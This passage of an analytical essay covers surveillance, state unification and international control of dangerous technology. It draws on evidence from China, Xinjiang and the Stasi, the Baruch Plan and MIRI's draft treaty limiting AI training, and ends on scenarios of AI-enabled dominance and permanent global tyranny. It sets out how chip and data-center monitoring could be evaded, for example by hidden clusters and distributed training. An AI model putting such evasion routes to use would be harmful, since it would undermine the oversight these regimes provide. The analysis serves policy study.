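Supporters of surveillance can reasonably reply that its greatest successes are invisible. Someone who gives up a plan because of cameras leaves no record, and an intelligence agency may hide a real success to protect its methods. But agencies also have an incentive to exaggerate doubtful successes, and when police arrest someone early, nobody can be sure that the person would have carried out the attack. Official lists of foiled plots could therefore be too short or too long.

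The oversight board's access to classified material overcame much of the problem of secrecy, but the board could not count the people the program had deterred. This matters less for the apocalyptic residual, because surveillance has to intercept its members rather than deter them, and interceptions leave records. But a year without an attack or an arrest would still be hard to interpret, since the system might be excellent or nobody might have tried an attack.

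Governments can get around part of this problem by sending in pretend attackers. In 2015, American news organizations reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. Screeners stopped only 4% of the attempts, even though they search every passenger and know roughly what to look for. The investigators may have known the checkpoints' weaknesses better than most terrorists do, and screening has probably improved since. But these tests are one of the few direct measurements of an interception rate.

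### Facial recognition and protest in China

The evidence on political control is better, and much of it comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao et al., 2023) examines whether Chinese authorities buy facial recognition in response to unrest, and whether the technology then reduces unrest. The researchers collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, and searched almost 3 million government contracts for purchases from facial recognition companies.

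The study found that security agencies bought more after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of variation, purchases rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

Finding out whether the technology worked was harder, because the places with the most unrest buy the most of it. A simple comparison could make facial recognition seem to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, which affects whether people gather but is beyond police control. They used 18 weather variables and same-day reports of unrest elsewhere in China to predict when a place was likely to have unrest. They then checked whether the same weather led to less unrest in prefectures that had already bought more facial recognition.

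Where police had previously bought one standard deviation more facial-recognition AI, unrest-prone weather had about a quarter less effect on protests. The reduction was about half where police had also bought high-resolution cameras. Cameras without facial recognition had no such effect, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies. This last result is evidence against the explanation that well-run prefectures both buy more technology and have fewer protests.

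Although the weather was effectively random, the purchases were not, so a prefecture that bought facial recognition may have become more repressive in other ways at the same time. Beraja and colleagues checked one of these, police hiring, and it made little difference, but they could not check everything. Their basic estimate is also imprecise and significant only at the 10% level, though it passes the usual 5% threshold in some versions with more controls. Censorship could distort the news reports as well, but the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are.

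A year after buying facial recognition, police departments were hiring fewer people, and more of their recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. A ruler who can replace patrol officers depends on fewer people's obedience, although this change was far too small to let a ruler do without a police force. The contracts also helped to pay for better tools of repression. Within two years of a first contract from a security agency in a place with recent unrest, a company was producing about 49% more software, including commercial products, and was about three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

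### Xinjiang

The most extreme case, which averages across China don't show, is Xinjiang, the western region where most of the country's Uyghurs live. Police there use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines information from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits, and picks out people for officers to investigate. In *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a phone app that connected officers to the platform. The app flagged lawful behavior, such as using a lot of electricity, rarely talking to neighbors or having WhatsApp on a phone.

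Later that year, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published leaked Chinese government documents, including a bulletin about one week in June 2017. That week, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", which meant the internment camps, and placed another 706 in criminal detention.

Southern Xinjiang has roughly 10 million people, so the platform was flagging about 350 people per million each day. The earlier calculation assumed only one false alarm per million. The week may have been unusual, but it is hard to believe that a large share of these people were about to commit violence.

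The documents record what officials did, so they show fairly directly that people flagged by the platform could be sent to camps, but they cannot show whether the platform prevented attacks. The Chinese government says Xinjiang has had no terrorist attacks since the end of 2016, and credits its own policies. But it expanded the camps, checkpoints and surveillance at about the same time, and allows little independent research. Even if the attacks did stop, nobody outside the government can tell how much the platform contributed, or whether a far less brutal policy would have worked as well.

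### Informers and self-censorship

Surveillance can also change people who never go to prison. In the 1980s the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 85,000 employees and 142,000 unofficial informers, together about 1.3% of the population. The informers were ordinary citizens who kept their jobs and reported on friends, neighbors and colleagues. At the same ratio, a world of 8.3 billion people would need about 110 million employees and informers.

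Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, estimated how Stasi surveillance affected East Germans after the state had disappeared. The Stasi might have sent more informers to places that were already distrustful or poor, so a simple comparison could mislead. But each Stasi district office decided for itself how heavily to spy, while the central government made almost all other policy. The researchers therefore compared neighboring counties on opposite sides of a district border, and isolated the part of the difference in spying that came from each district's general approach. A long-running survey let them group people by where they had lived in 1989, even if they later moved.

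One standard deviation more spying, which is about 14 additional informers per 10,000 people, had these effects:

| Outcome after reunification | Effect |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.1 standard deviations lower |
| Interest in politics | 0.26 standard deviations lower |
| Intention to vote | 4.5 percentage points lower |
| Time spent unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |
| Monthly income of those in work | €84 lower |

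The method fails if neighboring counties already differed, or if districts with more informers also treated people differently in other ways. Lichter and colleagues found no significant differences in voter turnout, unemployment and similar measures from the 1920s and 1930s, but with only 102 observations they could have missed moderate differences. Because East Germany's government was centralized, other district policies are a less likely explanation, but some local officials may have applied the rules more harshly than others.

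It is also unclear how far the results apply to surveillance by machines. Learning that a friend was an informer gives someone a reason to distrust people in general that being watched by a camera does not. AI surveillance might therefore damage trust between citizens less than informers did, but reduce their willingness to take part in politics just as much.

In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney looked for evidence that surveillance made people in the United States more cautious about what they read. He counted monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, from January 2012 to August 2014, and compared the months before and after Snowden's revelations. Views had been rising before the revelations, then dropped suddenly by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the measure, and continued to decline. Articles on less sensitive subjects did not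 show the same pattern.

This design assumes that nothing else reduced interest in terrorism at about that time. That is a strong assumption, because the news affects what people look up, and the Boston Marathon bombing had taken place only two months earlier. Penney also could not see who had stopped reading. But if the effect is real, the program deterred people from reading encyclopedia articles even though the oversight board found no evidence that anyone was deliberately misusing it. The board expected the program to discourage journalists' sources and members of advocacy groups from making calls.

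### What AI has changed

The Stasi needed people to listen to its recordings and read its reports. AI models can now transcribe and translate speech, summarize messages and answer questions about hours of video, and they can do this with data from millions of people at once.

Words are especially cheap to process. If a person says and writes 16,000 words a day, a language model would process them as about 21,000 tokens, or fragments of text. In 2025, the cheapest commercial models cost about $0.10 per million tokens. At that price, processing one person's words would cost less than a dollar a year, and processing everyone's would cost about $6.4 billion a year.

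Video is much more expensive. If a model converts each image into 250 tokens and looks at one image a second for 16 hours a day, it costs about $530 per person per year at the same price. Bostrom assumed $140 for the whole Panopticon. Looking once every ten seconds would cut the cost to about $53, but the model could miss what an attacker does between images. The $530 and $53 estimates leave out microphones, cameras, networks, transcription and the officers who check the alarms. The cheapest models are also not the most accurate.

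Facial recognition can already be very accurate at a narrow task. London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than 3 million faces with live cameras in the year to September 2025, and reported 962 arrests and only ten false alerts, or about three per million faces. But the cameras compare faces with a list of people the police already want to find, so they would not pick out a plotter who is not on it. The number of false alerts also does not measure how many wanted people the cameras missed.

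Recognizing an intention is much harder than recognizing a face. A model can learn faces from millions of labeled photographs, but very few people have tried to destroy civilization, so it has hardly any examples of their preparations to learn from. It could search for known steps, such as handling a particular chemical, but an attacker using a new technology might take steps that nobody has thought to include.

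Many governments, including democracies, buy these tools. A 2019 inventory by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace already covered 75 countries. Its examples, some of which Beraja and colleagues list, include Huawei's "safe city" system in Laos and Israeli software that helps Brazil's federal police investigate drug smugglers.

### Courts and suppliers

Courts and legislatures have stopped or limited some of this surveillance. The full federal appeals court covering Baltimore ruled that the city's surveillance flights had violated the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, according to the Policing Project's *Civil Rights & Civil Liberties Audit of Baltimore's Aerial Investigation Research (AIR) Program*. Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records in 2015.

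But the NSA program shows how long a secret system can avoid such limits. A special court had approved it since 2006 after hearing only from the government, and did not explain its legal reasoning in an opinion until August 2013, after the leak. The oversight board then concluded that the law the program relied on did not authorize it.

The European Union's AI Act has banned most police use of live facial recognition in public places since February 2025. It makes exceptions for imminent terrorist threats, among other things, and does not apply to national security. The strongest cases for preventive surveillance therefore fall largely outside the ban.

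The companies that make AI can also refuse to supply it. Anthropic came into conflict with the US Defense Department over domestic surveillance. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless': US judge blocks the Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic* reports that the department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. After contract negotiations broke down, the department labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. The government also ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company and told military contractors not to do unrelated business with it.

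In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in Northern California ruled against the government over its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security, according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that she considered the designation retaliation for the company's public criticism of the government's position in the negotiations. Her order blocked the measures against Anthropic but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier. Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, considers this distinction central to the case.

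A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld the supply chain label, with one judge dissenting. Anthropic was considering what to do next, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The appeals court does not hear appeals from California, so it did not overturn Lin's ruling, and the two courts now disagree about whether the label was justified. The cases concern how the government may treat a supplier that refuses its terms and do not settle whether it may use AI for domestic surveillance.

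A company that refuses is a little like the soldier whom Hobbes allowed to decline to fight. Its refusal matters most when the government has no good substitute. The Defense Department can turn to other companies, and any government can run a model that its developer has released for download, in which case there may be nobody left to refuse. The company and the judges could also resist because they were independent of the department, and critics of a singleton fear that companies and judges would lose that independence under one.

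### Political control needs less accuracy

None of these systems has come close to the earlier requirement of missing only one attempt in 8 million. The phone records uncovered no plots, and London's cameras look for people whom the police have already identified. Airport screeners, the only system with a measured interception rate, stopped 4% of the tests, which is several orders of magnitude short of the requirement. Most of the evaluations did not measure interception, so the exact size of the gap is unknown for the other systems.

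A government needs far less surveillance to control its population than to stop every plotter. Suppose cameras identify 10% of the people at any protest. Someone who attends ten protests has a 65% chance of being identified at least once (1 − 0.9^10), and that risk may keep them at home. But a plotter who has to succeed only once has a 90% chance of evading the same system.

Protests also need crowds, so a government can prevent a protest by discouraging enough people, almost regardless of who they are. False alarms waste officers' time when they are looking for a bomb, but they may help a ruler who wants obedience, because innocent people see that anyone can end up in a camp. In China, facial recognition reduced the effect of weather that makes unrest more likely by only a quarter. That is quite useful against protesters, though it would be far too little against an apocalyptic residual.

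So surveillance seems likely to enable political control well before it can reliably intercept plotters, and in Xinjiang it already has. Faster progress in AI would not obviously change this order, because a system that got better at recognizing plotters would usually get better at recognizing dissidents too. The order could be different for a system that monitored only a few dangerous materials and could not track people, but governments have mostly not built systems like that.

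Surveillance also does not guarantee control. The Stasi had about one employee or informer for every 75 people in East Germany, but it could not stop the protests of 1989 from bringing down the government.

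## History: political unification and the international control of dangerous technology

The surveillance systems of Baltimore, London and Xinjiang each belong to a city or a state, but a singleton would need an authority above all states. Bostrom expects a singleton partly because political units have grown larger over a long period. Several researchers have measured this trend and tried to estimate when it would leave only one state.

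### The falling number of states

In his 2005 lecture *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, the anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated that the world had about half a million independent political units in 1500 BC, most of them single villages. By 2005 it had 193. Carneiro, who had published a paper on the political unification of the world in 2004, called the trend toward a world state "irresistible". When an interviewer asked how long it would take, he answered "hundreds of years, maybe thousands".

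His two counts are enough for a rough date. If the number of units falls by the same percentage every year, the annual rate r satisfies

193 = 500,000 × e^(−3,504 × r)

r ≈ 0.0022

The number then halves about every 310 years and reaches one after ln 193 / r ≈ 2,350 years, or around the year 4350.

This method counts China and a small island as one state each. The political scientist Rein Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, used an "effective number" of states that gives more weight to large ones:

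N = A² / (A₁² + A₂² + A₃² + …)

Here A is the world's total land area and A₁, A₂, … are the areas of individual states. If four states hold 45%, 29%, 21% and 5% of the land, N is 3. Over 5,000 years, the effective number of states fell from nearly a million to 24 by area, and from about a thousand to 15 by population. Taagepera's curves reach a single state around the year 4000. *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) puts the date at about 3700 by area and 5000 by population, or 4600 after allowing for the size of the largest states. *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data* (Peregrine, Ember and Ember, 2004) fits a different kind of curve to 289 archaeological cases from the past 12,000 years and concludes that a world state is likely by the year 5000.

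The dates agree roughly, but they all come from the same history, and the early part of it is poorly known. There is no count of villages for 1500 BC, so Taagepera measured the areas of states in historical atlases and assumed that the blank areas held small polities, perhaps as small as a family. This assumption matters less than it might seem, because his measure depends mostly on the largest states. More worryingly, his model predicts that the effective number of polities by population should be about the square root of the number by area. The number by area was 24, so the number by population should have been about 5, but it was 15.

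The recent past also runs against the trend toward unification. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now. Some of the newcomers, such as Japan and Italy, had existed all along, but most came from the breakup of empires. According to *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses*, decolonization partly masks the long trend, which continues in the growing size of the leading powers and in international organizations. That may be right, but anyone who counts the formation of empires as evidence for the trend should also count their breakup as evidence against it. Taagepera found that large states typically stay above half their peak size for only 130 years, and that this figure has not changed in five millennia.

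The most serious objection concerns the last merger, since war can unite only those who have an enemy. Carneiro thought war had created the first states, but only where the losers could not leave. Defeated villagers in the Amazon could clear another patch of forest, but those in the valleys of coastal Peru, hemmed in by desert, mountains and sea, had to stay and submit, so villages there combined into chiefdoms and chiefdoms into kingdoms. The whole Earth is now closed in much the same way, which seems to favor further unification. But Carneiro also thought societies "never voluntarily give up their sovereignty", and *Sociocultural Systems* quotes an earlier statement of his that they cannot do so without overriding pressure from outside. *Evolution of Complex Hierarchical Societies* likewise explains the growth of societies by warfare between groups, and leaves open whether that growth will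 continue until one society covers the globe.

If two great blocs remained, one could conquer the other, though a nuclear war might leave little to unite. They could also merge peacefully, but they would have no outside enemy to motivate them. Advocates of global governance hope that a shared danger, such as engineered pandemics or advanced AI, could provide that motivation instead.

The trend therefore gives some support to the singleton hypothesis, which is only that a singleton will form eventually, but it is a poor guide to this century. Taagepera and Nemčok warn that "projections are not predictions". The growth of states has also been uneven, with sudden jumps around 3000 BC, 600 BC and AD 1600. Taagepera links the jump around 600 BC to light cavalry. AI might cause another jump, and its timing could not be predicted by extending a smooth curve.

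### The Baruch Plan

Governments have occasionally tried to put a dangerous technology under common control without first forming a world state. The most ambitious attempt began in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs.

That March, a group of advisers to the State Department, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. They thought inspection alone would fail because the same materials and plants can serve a power station or a bomb, so inspectors would have to guess what each government intended. The authority would own or control the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. It would license and inspect safer activities, such as research with small reactors. A government with its own enrichment plant would then be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for. The authority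 would spread its plants among many countries so that a state that seized those on its territory would gain no lasting lead.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed as negotiator, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June, adding swift punishment for violators. Any permanent member of the Security Council can veto UN enforcement, so Baruch insisted that no state be allowed to use its veto to escape punishment for an atomic violation. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones, but only after the control system was working.

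Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months, then settle the details of control. His proposal also kept the veto.

Each plan's order of steps would have left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium deposits and give up its own project while the Americans still had bombs and the knowledge to make more. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have disarmed before anyone could check whether other countries were secretly building bombs. The Soviet government also expected the United States and its friends to dominate any international authority. The Americans tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, during the talks, which probably added to Soviet distrust.

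The UN commission approved the plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union would not accept it, and the talks had reached an impasse by 1948. The Soviets tested their first atomic bomb in August 1949.

Historians disagree about whether a better plan could have succeeded. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and his spies inside the American project had already saved his scientists a lot of work. He seems unlikely to have accepted any arrangement that left the United States ahead, even temporarily. The veto probably mattered less than the order of the steps, because punishing a great power means war under any voting rule. The Atomic Development Authority would have had a monopoly on the materials for bombs but no army. Its members would have had to do the fighting, so it would not have been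 a singleton.

### Nuclear inspectors and secret microbes

The world ended up with a weaker system, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, under which states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear material. Inspectors compare records with measurements, seal containers and install cameras. They try to detect the loss of as little as 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people expected in the 1960s, although alliances, expense and American pressure also help explain this.

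The system has failed both to detect a weapons program and to stop one after inspectors found signs of it. In the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites while Iraq ran a large undeclared weapons program. They learned its extent only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then drew up broader inspection rights, which apply only to states that accept them. In North Korea, samples that inspectors took in 1992 indicated that the country had produced more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea refused them further access, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

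The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it and then secretly expanded its own program, much of it inside an apparently civilian organization called Biopreparat. At its height, the program employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, which some Western experts found plausible. Western governments learned how large the program was from a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the program in 1992.

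Inspectors might not have done much better than the defectors. American and British experts visited several Soviet laboratories in January 1991 and saw suspicious-looking equipment, but their hosts called the work defensive. Tanks that grow bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, and a laboratory that destroys its stocks can regrow them from one hidden vial. States spent years negotiating an inspection system for the convention, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, saying it would expose commercial and military secrets without catching cheats.

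Nuclear inspection works as well as it does because a bomb needs scarce material that is hard to make without large, expensive plants. Inspectors can measure the material, and satellites can often detect the plants. Biological weapons require neither scarce material nor large plants. Nuclear and biological inspections also both depend on a government's consent, which North Korea withdrew as soon as nuclear inspectors found something suspicious.

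Rivals can agree to intrusive inspections despite deep distrust. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives the example of the START treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union. But those treaties only limited missiles. Small inspection errors matter little when each side keeps thousands of warheads, whereas under a complete ban, a few hidden warheads could be decisive. The last of the treaties, New START, expired in February 2026.

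### Chips and models

As a control problem, advanced AI resembles a nuclear weapon during training and a biological weapon afterward. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips, which come from a handful of factories and sit mostly in large data centers. The finished model is a file of about one terabyte that fits on a portable drive and can run on a few chips.

Barnett, a researcher at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks a workable agreement has to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them. Developers routinely save many copies of a model during training, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival afterward that every copy is gone. States would then have to monitor every small cluster of chips that could run the model. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could directly cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build another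 model that could, or do either after modification.

MIRI published a full draft treaty in November 2025, written by Aaron Scher and colleagues for a coalition led by the United States and China. These are its main provisions:

- *Training.* No one may use more than 10^24 calculations to train a model, about a twentieth of what outside researchers think OpenAI used for GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Training that uses between 10^22 and 10^24 is legal but monitored.
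- *Chips.* Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about half a million dollars in 2025, must move the chips to a monitored data center. Governments track new chips from the factory onward.
- *Research.* Governments ban research that would advance AI's general capabilities or help people train models beyond the monitors' reach.
- *Inspection.* Members check one another's data centers, share intelligence and can demand inspections of suspicious sites.
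- *Enforcement.* Members may respond to violations with measures that range from trade restrictions to sabotage and, in the last resort, military force. These apply to states outside the treaty too.

The draft would let people keep using existing models because it assumes these models are not yet catastrophically dangerous. That assumption gets weaker with every new generation of models, and governments would have to recheck it when they signed.

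The limit on chips fits the limit on training fairly well. An H100 can perform about 10^15 calculations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that. Sixteen chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 calculations. But 100 hidden clusters of that size would need only 18 days if their owners could link them efficiently. Developers keep getting better at training across distant sites, and companies continue to publish their methods.

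### How the window could close

Barnett's larger worry is that training keeps getting more efficient. The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls 3-fold to 60-fold a year, depending on the estimate. Suppose the first catastrophically dangerous model would take 10^27 calculations to train today. The table shows how soon someone could train an equally capable model with far fewer.

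| Computing power | Calculations | Years at 3-fold a year | Years at 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty's training limit | 10^24 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| 16 H100 chips for a year | 2 × 10^23 | 7.8 | 2.1 |
| One high-end gaming chip for a year | 2 × 10^21 | 11.9 | 3.2 |

The starting figure is an assumption, and progress may slow or help small models less than large ones. Still, a treaty that limited chips but not research would probably provide a delay of years rather than decades. The draft therefore restricts research as well.

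Policing research requires monitoring researchers. Barnett suggests that governments could keep track of leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work, which is feasible while few people can advance the field. States would also have to show one another that they had no secret programs, and Biopreparat, which concealed a Soviet bioweapons program, is a bad precedent. AI companies are racing to automate the research, and if they succeed, restrictions on human researchers will achieve much less.

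Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on AI in the Trump White House, doubted in 2025 that anyone could police limits on AI without global surveillance. Whether he is right depends on how much hardware a dangerous model needs. While it needs thousands of chips, inspectors can track chips and watch data centers but leave almost everyone else alone, which is much less intrusive than a camera around every neck. If distributed training improves, Barnett suggests lowering the permitted size of private clusters, having internet providers look for suspicious data transfers, or giving the job to intelligence agencies, all of which would put more people under watch. If one consumer chip became enough, he thinks control through computing power would probably be infeasible, and the remaining option would look a lot like Bostrom's Panopticon. Ball's doubt therefore seems premature as an objection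 to inspecting data centers today, but it is a strong reason not to rely on such inspections permanently.

### Agreement or dominance

A treaty body that inspected data centers would come close to being a singleton if it could stop a great power from leaving and from training whatever AI systems it liked, but it would not be one if its members could leave. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes two ways in which rapid AI progress might produce a global government. Major powers could agree to stronger governance to manage the new technologies and avoid racing each other. Or one country or coalition could become much more powerful than the rest of the world combined, and govern it in practice. Hobbes thought a single state could also begin by agreement or by conquest, and that a conqueror had all the rights of a sovereign whom the people had chosen.

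Dominance could come from a small head start. In ordinary exponential growth, a country that is one year ahead stays ahead by the same ratio. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider what happens if growth itself accelerates, so that the economy's size at time t is e^(t²). For a country that is one unit of time ahead, the ratio is

e^((t + 1)²) / e^(t²) = e^(2t + 1)

The leader's economy is about 20 times as large as the follower's at t = 1 and about 150 times at t = 2, although both are on the same path. This toy formula leaves out spying, trade and copying, which all help followers catch up.

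A rival that saw this coming might attack while it still could. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this Thucydides' Trap, the idea that a power may go to war to stop another from overtaking it. A follower might do the same to stop a leader from becoming impossible to catch. Their other example resembles Bostrom's "safe first strike". If a nuclear-armed state were about to complete an effective missile defense, its rivals might feel pressure to strike before the defense was ready, even if it intended no attack.

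An agreement can also create dangers. States that expect a ban may stockpile chips beforehand, as Barnett notes, and the stockpiles would alarm their rivals. If one country were well ahead, the problem of 1946 would recur, because a freeze would preserve that country's lead and full disclosure might end it. Once a treaty was in force, a false alarm about a hidden data center could lead to an attack on it. Force can also backfire, as it did after Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Iraq responded by expanding its nuclear weapons program and hiding it, which is partly why inspectors missed it.

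In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare an international halt to advanced AI development with an American national project to build advanced AI first and control its development worldwide. They rate the risk of war as low under the halt and high under the national project, and the risk of a bad lock-in, such as a permanent global dictatorship, as medium under the halt and high under the project. Barnett and Scher favor a halt, and their ratings are judgments that assume it works. The years of bargaining and suspicion before a halt took effect might be the riskiest. The ranking is still reasonable, because an agreement leaves in place several powers that can refuse or resist, whereas a successful bid for dominance removes them. Other powers therefore have a reason to prevent such a bid, which makes war more likely.

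### Where control stands in late 2026

No treaty limits the training of AI, and no international body has the right to inspect a data center. The United Nations set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance in 2025, but neither can issue orders. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and states need not apply it to national security.

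According to Barnett's paper, published in August 2026, the conditions for control are still fairly good. Most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers, the chip supply chain is extremely concentrated, and two countries lead the field. But smuggling and legal sales are spreading chips to more places, and he thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive verification today. He recommends steps that would preserve the option of a halt without starting one. Chips could be required to report their location to function, small customers could rent computing power instead of buying chips, and the United States and China could tell each other where their major data centers are. Engineers would still have to build monitoring that can withstand a state's attempts to defeat it, ideally without exposing what the chips are doing.

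Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or which model will be the first that is too dangerous to allow. Barnett thinks some of the political obstacles, including states' refusal of inspections, are reversible, but that algorithmic progress and the creation of a dangerous model are almost impossible to reverse. Governments could therefore agree to inspections too late for them to be much use.

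## Whether a global tyranny could become permanent

Barnett and Scher list a permanent global dictatorship among the dangers of a national bid to control advanced AI. The worst tyrannies of the twentieth century fell or softened within a few decades. Whether a global tyranny would do the same depends partly on why those did.

### How past tyrannies ended

The economist Bryan Caplan took up this question in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Totalitarian regimes try to remake human nature, which requires mass terror because most people do not want to change. They killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. But Nazi Germany lasted less than 13 years, the Soviet government killed far fewer of its citizens after Stalin died in 1953, and China changed course soon after Mao died in 1976.

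Caplan thinks only military defeat could have removed the Nazis. Hitler had no serious opposition at home, and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy, so with more caution he could probably have ruled for life, as Stalin and Mao did. Caplan slightly overstates Hitler's security, since army officers nearly killed him with a bomb in July 1944, though Germany was losing the war by then.

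The Soviet and Chinese regimes softened when new leaders took over. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave laborers, and Deng Xiaoping let China's farms become private in practice. Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms went further than the Soviet system could survive, and the country disintegrated in 1991. Caplan argues that these systems were most secure when they worked worst, while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, so their failures do not explain why they changed. Later leaders had better conditions but were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth.

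He thinks they lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can shut out this knowledge, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it cannot borrow ideas from abroad. Eventually it may fall so far behind that foreigners can overthrow it at little risk. A totalitarian regime therefore has to choose between exposing its future leaders to the outside world and falling behind its rivals.

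The leaders of a totalitarian world government would have no freer country to compare it with, and it could stagnate for centuries without anyone overtaking it. For this reason Caplan considers world government the most dangerous political development, and puts the chance of a lasting totalitarian one at 5%. He expects any world government to begin democratically, perhaps through gradual mergers like the European Union's, but fears it might later become totalitarian. Bostrom's paper on the singleton had suggested that one country might instead use a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to subjugate the others. Caplan answers that no country is likely to keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough. But if growth accelerated as in the example in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a short head start could be enough.

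Caplan worries most about technologies that would solve the problem of succession. Surveillance is low on his list. After Stalin, the Soviet government kept its people in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and hidden skeptics inside the party eventually undid the system. Brain scans or genetic tests might one day expose such skeptics before they reached the top, and life extension might make successors unnecessary.

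Caplan admits that he has very few cases to go on, and that the collapse of the Soviet bloc counts as only one.

### How autocrats lose power

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik identified 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008 other than through natural death or a constitutional process such as an election. He could establish what happened to 303 of them.

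| How the leader fell | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratize | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Insiders are dangerous because a dictator cannot rule without allies, and no court or police force can enforce the bargains between them. The allies can stop a dictator from taking more power only by threatening to remove him. Sometimes a dictator gains so much power that they can no longer threaten him. Svolik's examples include Stalin, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Qaddafi, whose rule ended with a stroke, a foreign invasion and a popular uprising, respectively. A world ruler with a machine army and a cure for aging might not have to fear any of these.

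The table is weaker evidence against Caplan than it seems. Foreigners removed only 5% of these leaders, but a regime can outlive its leader. Svolik counts Khrushchev's removal by his colleagues in 1964 as a removal by insiders, yet the Soviet regime survived and became less tolerant of criticism. Even when a whole regime falls, another autocracy often replaces it. In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz assembled data on 280 autocratic regimes and note that this happens in about half of all regime changes.

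A dictator's natural death seems even less likely to end a regime. In *When Dictators Die*, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. In 87% of cases the regime was still intact through the following year, compared with 43% after other kinds of exit, according to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*. This does not refute Caplan, because the figures do not measure how regimes treat people. Stalin and Mao both died in office during this period, and their regimes survived but changed how they treated people.

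The data also suggest that curing aging would most help the dictators who are already hardest to remove. The researcher Anders Sandberg estimated that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without aging, since most lose power in other ways first. But among dictators with personal control who have already ruled for 20 years, death is the main way they lose power, according to an interview in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023).

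### How AI could preserve a regime

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman go much further than Caplan in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They argue that AGI would make it feasible to build an institution that faithfully pursued almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They say little about how likely this is, and they assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create the institution and give it the means to defend itself.

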